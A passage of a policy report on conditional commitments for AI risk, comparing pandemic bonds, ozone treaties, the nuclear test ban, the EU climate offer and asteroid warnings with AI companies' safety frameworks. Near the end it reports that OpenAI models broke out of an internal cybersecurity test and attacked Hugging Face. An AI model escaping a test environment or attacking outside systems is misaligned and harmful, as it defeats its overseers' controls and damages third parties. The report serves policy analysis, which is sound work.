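The result depends on many assumptions. Glennerster and colleagues used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate that the chance of one at least as bad as Covid-19 is about 1 per cent a year. They valued a life at $1.3 million, discounted the future at 4 per cent a year, and assumed that vaccines would prevent half of the harm that remained after other measures. They also assumed the factories could earn back 70 per cent of their costs between pandemics by making ordinary vaccines.

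They then varied the assumptions one at a time, and preparing in advance stayed better than waiting until they assumed pandemics were about 20 times less likely than the published estimate. The believing and sceptical states in the earlier worked example also differed by a factor of 20 (40 per cent against 2). Two governments that far apart on the likelihood of pandemics could therefore both find the vaccine programme roughly worth its cost, provided the more worried one held the published estimate and they agreed on everything else. With AI, they would also disagree about the size of the harm and whether the preparation would work, and they have no 400-year record to consult.

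A country could gain from preparing vaccines without waiting for others to join. The United States would gain an estimated $61 billion by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion, because each could vaccinate its own people. Preparing vaccines is therefore easier than preparing for an AI danger that one unprepared state could impose on every country.

The good return has not been enough to keep vaccine factories open. At their peak, manufacturers made 580 million doses a month of the newer mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Even at that rate, vaccinating 70 per cent of the world would take more than a year and a half, but Glennerster and colleagues report that companies were closing plants or converting them to other uses as demand fell. They propose paying owners an annual fee to keep capacity in reserve and encouraging them to use it for other vaccines in the meantime, partly to make sure it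 works, because some reserve capacity failed during Covid-19 due to contamination.

Governments could try something similar for AI by paying security firms and private auditors a retainer. These contractors would work for commercial clients in normal times, but governments would have the right to call on them when a trigger occurs. A sceptical finance ministry would object less to a retainer than to a full-time inspectorate that had no work until then. The auditors' commercial clients might include the developers they would have to inspect, though, so the contracts would need strict rules about conflicts of interest.

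### The pandemic bonds

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, and help came late. Jim Yong Kim, the World Bank's president, wanted money ready for the next outbreak. The result was the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which arranged funding in advance and tied it to a trigger. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) covers the facility's history.

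In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money and the bank would give it to the world's poorest countries. In the meantime the investors earned high interest, up to 11.5 per cent on the riskier bonds. Reinsurance companies sold the bank another $105 million of cover on similar terms. Rich countries, mainly Germany, Japan and Australia, paid the premiums and also filled a separate cash fund for outbreaks that did not meet the conditions.

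The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and more than 20 per cent of all cases were confirmed ones.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR Worldwide, an independent modelling company.

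The rules for Ebola were similar. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people. The first payment, of $45 million, was due at 250 deaths, but only if the disease had also killed at least 20 people in a second country. Only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda, so the investors kept their money. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Strohecker, a Reuters reporter, that the bank had designed the bonds for outbreaks that crossed borders. The separate cash fund paid $61.4 million towards the Congo outbreak and a smaller one before it.

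The second-country rule made the payment depend on the spread that the money was meant to prevent, so keeping Ebola out of Uganda would also have blocked it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, pointed out another weakness, that poor countries may not record every death. An AI trigger that relied on reported incidents would have the same weakness.

Covid-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. China reported the first cases on 31 December 2019, so the 12-week rule alone ruled out any payment before 24 March. The outbreak met the growth condition on 31 March. AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data to confirm this and reported it on 16 April, five weeks after the World Health Organization had called Covid-19 a pandemic. On 27 April the bank allocated $195.84 million, the most the rules allowed for a coronavirus, to 64 countries. It finished transferring the money in September.

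The bank defended this timing by saying that the money came early in the outbreak for the countries concerned. They had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world's total, when the conditions were met. By 24 April they had 35,195, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). Reported cases rose more than sevenfold between the trigger and the decision about who would get the money, even though nobody seriously disputed that there was a pandemic. This is the certification delay from the earlier lead-time calculation, and two rival governments arguing over an AI test would probably take longer than 27 days.

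The payment was also small. The bank committed up to $160 billion, about 800 times as much, to its wider response to Covid-19. *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*, by the bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, described the facility's contribution as "small and not rapid". Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums for the coverage. The economist Lawrence Summers, whom Kim had quoted when introducing the bonds, called them "a dumb idea" and compared them to insuring a toaster.

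Olga Jonas, who worked at the bank for over three decades, said the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payment less likely. In her view, the bank already had billions of dollars for emergencies and did not need to pay investors for more.

The defenders have some good points. Kim said governments had not been a reliable source of emergency money and that the facility held as much as the bank could raise. Gunther Kraut of the reinsurer Munich Re argued that the premiums were reasonable for a new kind of risk. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* says the triggers were too complex but calls it regrettable that the bank gave up after one attempt. Better triggers would have fixed the delay but raised the price, because investors charge more when they are more likely to lose their money.

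The bonds did raise new money early, rather than only setting a rule for releasing existing cash. Investors put up $320 million three years before Covid-19 because they thought they would probably get it back. A sceptical state is in a similar position. Suppose the state in the worked example that put the danger at 2 per cent deposited 15, to be forfeited if the AI trigger occurred. It would expect to lose 0.3, while the believing state, at 40 per cent, would expect to gain 6. If the money could still do some good after the trigger, any fee between those amounts, paid by the believing state to the sceptic, would leave both better off by their own estimates. The fee would also test the sceptic's sincerity, because a government that secretly feared AI would ask for more.

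Such a deposit would leave two problems unsolved. Somebody would have to pay the fee in advance, as the donors did, and those donors were already worried about pandemics. The money would also arrive only after the trigger. The World Bank's rules did not allow countries to spend its money on preparedness, or even allow the unaffected neighbours of a country with an outbreak to receive any. Governments can buy masks and medicines within weeks, but they can't get experienced inspectors or secure data centres that quickly, so a similar fund for AI would mainly help those that had already prepared.

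### Cash before the flood

The United Nations has had better results with a simpler arrangement called anticipatory action. Its emergency fund and aid agencies agree beforehand which forecast will trigger action, what each agency will do, and how much money the fund will release. In July 2020 a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh triggered the plan, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river before the water peaked.

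Ashley Pople and colleagues evaluated the payments in 2021 and found that households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than comparable households that did not. Three months later, recipients were still eating better, and they had lost fewer possessions and borrowed on less costly terms. The agencies did not choose the recipients at random, so part of the difference may have other causes. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan cite the study in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* as part of a growing body of evidence for the benefits of responding early to disasters.

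Both schemes set their triggers in advance, but the Bangladeshi scheme used a forecast of harm, while the World Bank's used a count of deaths. Families in Bangladesh could also use the cash at once, without equipment or training. Hydrologists can check their forecasts against many past floods, and a false alarm would have wasted little, because poor families would still have benefited from the $53. A false alarm about an AI model could harm its developer badly and would make people less likely to believe the next one.

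The trigger in Bangladesh only determined when some of the money would leave the UN's emergency fund, which donors had already filled and which pays for many kinds of disaster. That is still valuable. Madhav and colleagues point out that a trigger lets officials act quickly on a decision they have effectively already made, before political pressure builds. They also argue that agencies that can count on money are more likely to keep their plans up to date. If so, a trigger can indirectly encourage a modest amount of preparation. But donors had to fill the fund first, and they may find it easier to give to a fund that is certain to be used. An AI fund that might never pay out would look less attractive to them, unless it could also pay for responses to ordinary cyberattacks.

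### What governments have budgeted for AI

The most traceable public money for AI preparedness goes to the national testing institutes. Britain made the clearest commitment. In 2023 it gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million. It also promised to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year, so the promise had survived a change of government.

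Other countries have spent less. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024. The United States Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute for the same year, about 3 cents per person. Before the 2000 election, the federal government spent about 50 cents per person each year on preparing for natural disasters, which Healy and Malhotra considered far too little.

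Ministers set all of these budgets without waiting for a trigger or a disaster, although AI was prominent in the news at the time. The British promise does include a condition for ending the funding, which continues unless the need for it disappears. A sceptical government could end it by deciding that the need had gone.

The institutes mostly pay for research and for testing models, which any evidence condition would require. They have no inspectors who could halt a training run, and their budgets are far too small to pay for security that could keep a hostile state from obtaining the leading companies' model weights. By comparison, the vaccine programme that Glennerster and colleagues proposed would cost $5 billion a year just to maintain.

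## Earlier treaties and alarms that depended on evidence

Before AI, governments had to make promises about dangers they could not yet prove, or promises that depended on what other countries did. Four examples are the treaties that protect the ozone layer, the nuclear test ban, a climate offer by the European Union, and the rules for warning about asteroids. They differ in the condition, who judged it, what governments had paid for by then, and the outcome.

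Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often conditional agreements work. The ozone treaties are famous because they succeeded, while negotiations that collapsed over a condition left few records. Estimating a success rate would require sampling agreements regardless of outcome, as Koremenos did when studying fixed durations. But a single case can refute the claim, for example, that governments never pay for the systems a treaty needs before the treaty binds them.

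### Ozone: limits before proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), estimates of the likely damage swung widely over the following years, and some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis.

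In March 1985, 28 countries signed the Vienna Convention. They included most of the countries that produced CFCs, but the convention set no binding targets, as Kuthunur notes in a history of the ozone agreements. The signatories agreed to share information, monitor CFCs, and regulate them if science gave a clear mandate, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. They also empowered UNEP to start negotiating a protocol with binding limits. Regulation depended on evidence, but the condition had no trigger, since nobody had defined a clear mandate or said who would decide whether one existed. The condition required little of governments, and those that opposed controls accepted it.

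Some were reluctant to pay even for the research. About two months after the signing, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. The British government, which opposed strong controls on CFCs, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had made the discovery. American chemical companies took over the funding because they wanted to settle the question either way. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), testimony to the US Senate, is the source for this account. Richard Benedick had been the chief American negotiator, so he was not neutral about his British opponents.

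The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and limited eight chemicals. By then the Antarctic ozone hole was alarming, but most scientists considered it an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. A government that insisted on observed harm before acting could reasonably have said that the evidence was still lacking.

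Proof that CFCs were destroying ozone came soon after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. An expedition was flying instruments over Antarctica while diplomats finished the text, and about two weeks after the signing it reported high chlorine levels and the largest seasonal ozone loss yet recorded. In March 1988, an international review found that ozone had also declined over the populated north and that CFCs were responsible.

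Waiting for proof would therefore have delayed the treaty by only about six months, plus the time needed to negotiate it. The negotiators could not have known that, and signing early had other advantages. Manufacturers learned that the market for CFCs would shrink, and governments already had a treaty they could tighten. The protocol set up expert panels to review the science, technology and costs periodically. With the panels' advice, governments extended the controls from eight chemicals to more than 90 and brought forward the dates for ending production. The panels could not impose these changes, so a government that doubted them still had a say in the decisions.

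Substitutes mattered at least as much as the science. Dialogue Earth argues that they made political action easier, and reports that DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world market for CFCs, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Benedick gives more weight to the treaty itself, whose targets were beyond the best technology available in 1987, and says companies raced to find substitutes only after it was signed. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T soon announced a citrus-based fluid for cleaning circuit boards.

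Both accounts are probably right. A company may have already developed a replacement but have no reason to build factories for it until a treaty guarantees demand. American producers and users of CFCs accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986, while European producers were still resisting them.

Cheaper substitutes can help persuade sceptics to accept a limit, as the worked example shows. A state that puts the danger at 2 per cent and the harm at 500 expects a loss of 10, so it will accept an unconditional limit that costs less than that. Cutting the cost from 100 to 9 would therefore win that state over, even if its estimate of the danger stayed the same.

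Poorer countries had a different objection. Early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat summed up the ozone issue to Benedick as "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The protocol created the first global environmental fund to help poorer countries, and companies from richer countries shared their methods. Developing countries then accepted their own schedules for ending production, and more than 180 countries eventually ratified the protocol. The fund resembles the cost transfer in the worked example, except that it paid mainly for compliance with existing limits. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the two agreements with helping to avoid two million cases of skin cancer a year.

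### A monitoring system for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion. It takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the mid-1990s, have ratified it. Anyone can check this reciprocity condition by counting ratifications. Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified. The other nine are the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not.

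The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but its signatories have spent heavily on preparing to monitor it. In November 1996 they created a commission, known as the CTBTO, to have the monitoring ready on the day the treaty takes effect. The commission's resources from 1997 to 2025 came to about $3.15 billion, of which $558 million was for installing and upgrading monitoring stations, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

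The CTBTO's monitoring network is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories were certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The network has detected all of North Korea's declared tests, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026).

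Countries that have not ratified the treaty, including China and the United States, are helping to build its monitoring network. A Chinese station passed certification in 2025. In March 2026, a team from Alaska finished a station in Antarctica, the last of its type that the United States had to build. It passed certification on 5 October, as reported in University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). The United States had signed the treaty 30 years earlier.

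This is the best evidence among the four cases that governments will pay for preparation before an obligation begins. The commission is also fairly cheap, with an annual budget of $139 million, less than twice what Britain alone spends on its AI institute.

But the United States and China already benefit from the money they spend. Even without the treaty in force, they can watch for other countries' tests, and the same data help with tsunami warnings and earthquake monitoring. Of CTBTO's 325 staff at the end of 2025, 181 worked on the stations and the data centre, and only 33 on inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. Still, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The previous exercise on that scale was in 2014. States are therefore willing to train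 a small number of inspectors occasionally, even though those inspectors may never have the right to inspect anything.

The commission also has trouble sustaining its funding. By the end of 2025, states had paid 84 per cent of that year's dues in dollars, down from 95 per cent a year earlier, and only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full. The budget for 2026 is no higher than in 2025, although some equipment has outlived its useful life.

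A dispute in February 2026 showed what the signatories lack. The United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and an American official said the test had registered a magnitude of about 2.75. China responded by urging the United States to recommit to the moratorium on testing, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

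The network had recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that the tremors were far below that level, so the data alone could not establish their cause. He added that the treaty provides ways to settle such disputes, but only once it is in force. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that Floyd had first said the stations detected nothing indicative of an explosion and mentioned the tremors more than ten days later. The two statements are compatible, since a tremor of unknown cause is not evidence of a test, but the later one did not help settle the argument.

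Requiring all 44 ratifications reassured each state that it would not be bound before its rivals. It also let any one of them block the treaty, and several had good reasons to want that power.

### The European Union's 30 per cent offer

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut emissions to at least 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, and offered a 30 per cent cut if other countries made similar efforts. According to EUbusiness, the 20 per cent target became European law after an agreement at the end of 2008, while the 30 per cent cut remained an offer.

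The EU's offer required other developed countries to make "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries to make "appropriate contributions" according to their responsibilities and capabilities (European Commission, 2009). In January 2010, a draft letter to the UN repeated the offer and asked developing countries to "contribute adequately", according to Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010).

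Neither wording includes a number, so the parties could disagree about what was comparable. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and 120 in 2005. If it promises to cut emissions to 20 per cent below their 2005 level, it will end at 96 units. The country can say that it has matched Europe's 20 per cent, but Europe, which counts from 1990, can say that the country has offered only 4 per cent. They could also compare the cost of the cuts, or emissions per person, and get different answers again. For developing countries, the parties had not even agreed on what kind of number to compare.

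The EU itself, rather than an outside body, would decide whether other countries had done enough, and a positive answer would oblige it to pay for deeper cuts. Its members disagreed about whether they wanted those cuts. France's environment minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, argued that moving to 30 per cent would give European companies a head start, but Italy was among the countries opposed, as DW's *Climate priorities* reports. A government that opposed the move, as Italy's did, had an incentive to judge other countries' efforts inadequate.

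The offer never took effect. Before the UN talks in Durban in late 2011, the EU's lead negotiator, Artur Runge-Metzger, said the offer would remain open but that relaxing its conditions was "politically not on the cards", Eco-Business reported in *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*. The comprehensive agreement the offer required was not reached, according to Climate Policy Info Hub, and the EU's target for 2020 remained 20 per cent.

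It is hard to tell whether a clearer condition would have done better. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) addresses this question by estimating how one large emitter's cuts would change other emitters' costs and examining what European politics would allow. An extra ten percentage points from Europe may have been too small a reward to change American or Chinese policy. It may also have impressed foreign voters very little, like the conditional pledges Aklin and colleagues tested.

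Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from later climate talks. They blame some of the Paris Agreement's difficulties on the fact that most national pledges are unconditional, and propose binding pledges that depend on one another. The European offer is weak evidence against this proposal because it was neither binding nor precise. In Oechssler and Reischmann's laboratory games, a computer could match conditional offers because every player contributed the same kind of points. Diplomats would first have to agree on a common unit for measuring contributions.

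The EU put the first 20 per cent into law without waiting for anyone else. This made its promise more credible, even to sceptical partners, but left it less to bargain with.

### The asteroid that crossed the threshold

The rules for asteroids have the clearest triggers of the four cases. Two international groups set them, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which brings together astronomers, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which brings together space agencies. Both date from 2014 and grew out of recommendations that the UN General Assembly had welcomed, according to IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017). A document from SMPAG lists the thresholds:

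| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Impact predicted within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit given |
| Start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | 50 years |

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Early calculations gave it about a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting the earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes how three centres, at NASA, at the European Space Agency and in Italy, calculated the chance separately and checked which observations the others were using. In late January their estimates still ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 per cent. On 27 January all three agreed that the chance had passed 1 per cent.

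Two days later IAWN sent its first official warning outside an exercise. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3 per cent. The UN passed the warning to member states the next day. Certification took two days, compared with the 27 days between the trigger and the allocation of money under the World Bank's pandemic bonds.

NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell below 1 per cent two days later. On 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 per cent and ended the alert.

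Such a rise and sudden fall is normal for a false alarm. Suppose, to simplify, that astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 earth-widths long, and that the earth lies on that line. The chance of a hit is then about 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 32 earth-widths and the earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. If further observations shorten it again, the earth will usually be off the line, and the chance drops to almost nothing. In January, a NASA astronomer had estimated a 70 per cent chance that the estimated chance of a hit would pass 1 per cent.

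The asteroid had probably met the mission planners' threshold, with a chance of impact above 1 per cent and a size between 40 and 90 metres. But in early February they concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action", according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). They agreed to watch the data and reconsider by April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych explains that the thresholds are recommended guidance and do not oblige anyone to act.

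Their decision was sensible. The possible impact was nearly eight years away, and better information was due within weeks, so waiting carried little risk. But even experts who had written the numerical trigger themselves and agreed on the evidence still used their discretion when the trigger was met. Governments with a motive to delay could make the same argument for waiting about an AI test.

If the news had been bad, not everything would have been ready. NASA engineers later calculated that a scouting mission would ideally have launched in December 2025 to reach the asteroid in early 2027. The engineer who led the analysis said nobody could currently prepare such a mission that fast. Without one, and without enough observations in 2025, astronomers would have had to wait until the asteroid returned in 2028 to refine the odds of an impact, leaving four years to deflect it.

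Governments had paid for the telescopes and the network, which they also wanted for science, but not for a spacecraft on standby. The test ban follows the same pattern, with most of the staff working on monitoring. The telescopes did serve their purpose, as at least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed more than 500 observations of 2024 YR4. The director of the UN's space office called the episode the "first real-time test of our planetary defence protocols" in a comment published by the Global Challenges Foundation.

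The thresholds also left a gap, because a trigger covers only the dangers its designers thought of. By June 2025 the asteroid had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the moon, which could have affected satellites, but the network had no instructions about the moon.

### How AI compares

| Case | Time available | What people could measure | Whose cooperation mattered | Commercial stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
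| Ozone | Decades, as it seemed in 1987 | Gases in the air, though their effects were long in doubt | A few producing countries at first, then nearly all | High until companies had substitutes |
| Test ban | No deadline | Explosions above about 500 tonnes | 44 named states | Low |
| EU climate offer | 13 years from the first offer | Emissions, but not "comparable" effort | All large emitters | High across most industries |
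| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Nearly 8 years | An orbit, with growing precision | A few space agencies | Almost none |
| Advanced AI | Unknown, possibly months | Test scores, whose link to harm is uncertain | At least the United States and China | Very high for developers and their governments |

AI advances much faster than diplomacy did in these cases. The Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention, which was quick for a treaty. At the pace METR found, AI time horizons would grow about 320-fold in that time. The test ban's monitoring network is still incomplete after nearly 30 years. Only the asteroid warning was fast enough to be a useful model, because the telescopes, the three centres and the mailing lists already existed.

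AI also differs from the asteroid in that a developer has a stake in its test results. Ozone is a better guide to how measurement can go wrong. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled with no visible effect on ozone, but once it passed about two parts per billion, the ozone suddenly collapsed. The software for American and Japanese satellites rejected such low readings as errors, so the satellites failed to raise the alarm. Anyone waiting for a gradual decline in ozone would have had no warning. An AI trigger that relies on a steady increase in minor incidents could fail in the same way.

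AI looks more promising in the number of countries involved, because an agreement might need only two at the start. That is closer to the handful of CFC producers than to the 44 states of the test ban. But those two, the United States and China, are both among the nine states keeping that treaty from taking effect. They are also unequal in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If each country promised restraint "comparable" to the other's, they could argue over whether that meant equal limits or limits that preserved the gap, much as countries argued over which year to count emissions from.

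The ozone treaties are probably most misleading as a precedent when it comes to money. A company that gave up CFCs could sell its customers something else, and one with a patented replacement stood to gain from a ban. A developer that holds back its best model has nothing equivalent to sell. The closest substitute would be a safeguard that let the developer release the model without the danger, and a company that had one might welcome a rule requiring it. Funding research into such safeguards is therefore a form of preparation that could make the promise itself less expensive to keep. It would do less to reassure a government that wants a powerful model for its armed forces and does not intend to sell it.

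## AI companies' if-then commitments in practice

A few AI companies have reached the triggers in their own if-then commitments, so there is a short record of how such promises work in AI. The record's weakness is that each company wrote its own promise, tested its own models and decided whether it had complied.

### What the companies promised

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul pledge in 2024 were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, as Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment noted. Each chose its own thresholds. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), so at least four of the sixteen had not.

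OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could create an unprecedented danger, and it needs safeguards even during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified what those safeguards must achieve, it must "halt further development" until it does. OpenAI decides what the standard requires, so it can end the halt by writing a standard and meeting it.

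Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the division made in February between the company's own plans and stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, for example, Anthropic's plans include ambitious security projects and central records of all critical development work. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

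Google DeepMind's first framework, which Karnofsky's primer also describes, gave the company more leeway. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, so it could keep its promise without pausing either.

The companies also measure the same danger differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind the best models by 9, a year at the doubled pace would multiply it by 81. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling, which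 is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, could reach Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. If two governments borrowed their triggers from different companies, they could agree on all the evidence and only one would have to act.

### Safeguards that were ready in time

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined the third level, ASL-3, in detail in September 2023, about twenty months before the company needed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, mainly because the model might help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons.

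The evidence on biological weapons fell into what Anthropic later called the "zone of ambiguity". Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not show how dangerous they were. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also inconclusive. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards whenever it was in doubt.

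The most important of them were classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights. It found all this feasible at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky's primer, published about eight months before the safeguards came into use, quotes the company as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams "have had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. (Red teams attack a company's own systems to find their weaknesses.)

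This is the most direct evidence that an if-then commitment can make someone pay for preparation before the trigger. But it is Anthropic's account of its own conduct, and the company might have hired many of the same people anyway. Unlike a sceptical state, Anthropic also expected to reach the threshold soon and could not sell its next model without the safeguards.

OpenAI also did some planning ahead for its High level. In December 2025 it was already planning as though its new models could reach that level in cybersecurity (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). It released the first model it treated that way in February 2026.

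### Promises that changed as the thresholds came near

PC Gamer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its original commitment to pause if safety procedures fell behind. The company had not yet reached the higher safety levels.

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the policy's structure: its tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could achieve the highest levels of security alone. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

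Critics replied that the old policy had read as unconditional. If Anthropic had always meant to stop only when its competitors did, it could have written that in 2023. They have a point, especially since METR was recommending an escape clause for competition the same month the policy came out. Anthropic's practical argument is also sound, because a promise to install security that nobody knows how to build amounts to a promise to stop indefinitely. But this means the company kept its promise at the level where safeguards were feasible and changed it before reaching the levels where they were not. A party's estimate of how hard a conditional promise will be to keep can change a good deal as the condition approaches.

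OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Under the previous version, it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a more dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. It also reported that safety experts were divided over the changes, though some praised the company for publishing the framework at all. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could trigger safeguards, arguing that society as a whole had to deal with most of that danger. Critics objected that society could hardly prepare for a model able to persuade almost anyone of anything.

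A company can have good reason to change its commitments, since it learns about its tests by using them. Anthropic's policy went through four further versions between April and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updates to the company's thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has corrected a bad threshold or avoided an inconvenient one.

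### If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards

OpenAI's escape clause allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

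Suppose, with invented scores, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 30. The last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 31. The condition about overall risk may prevent that, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met. The least careful developer therefore strongly influences what everyone else must do, which is the outcome the clause is meant to limit.

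Anthropic aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It has also promised that if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

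The difference matters most when a company doesn't know what its competitors are doing. OpenAI remains bound until it can confirm that another developer has gone ahead. Anthropic isn't bound to the stronger measures until it can establish that it leads its competitors or that they are complying, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In a treaty, a sceptical government would probably prefer Anthropic's version for itself, but its partners would be wise to insist on OpenAI's.

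### Astra reaches the Critical level

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test that they were taking with reduced safeguards. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the attack might already have met the Critical trigger in OpenAI's framework, which includes devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general instruction. OpenAI had rated its models no higher than High. Under the framework, an internal group of senior staff weighs the evidence and OpenAI's leadership decides, so no outsider could settle whether the trigger had been met.

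OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. On the night of 6 August it concluded that a different model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company did not stop all development of the model.

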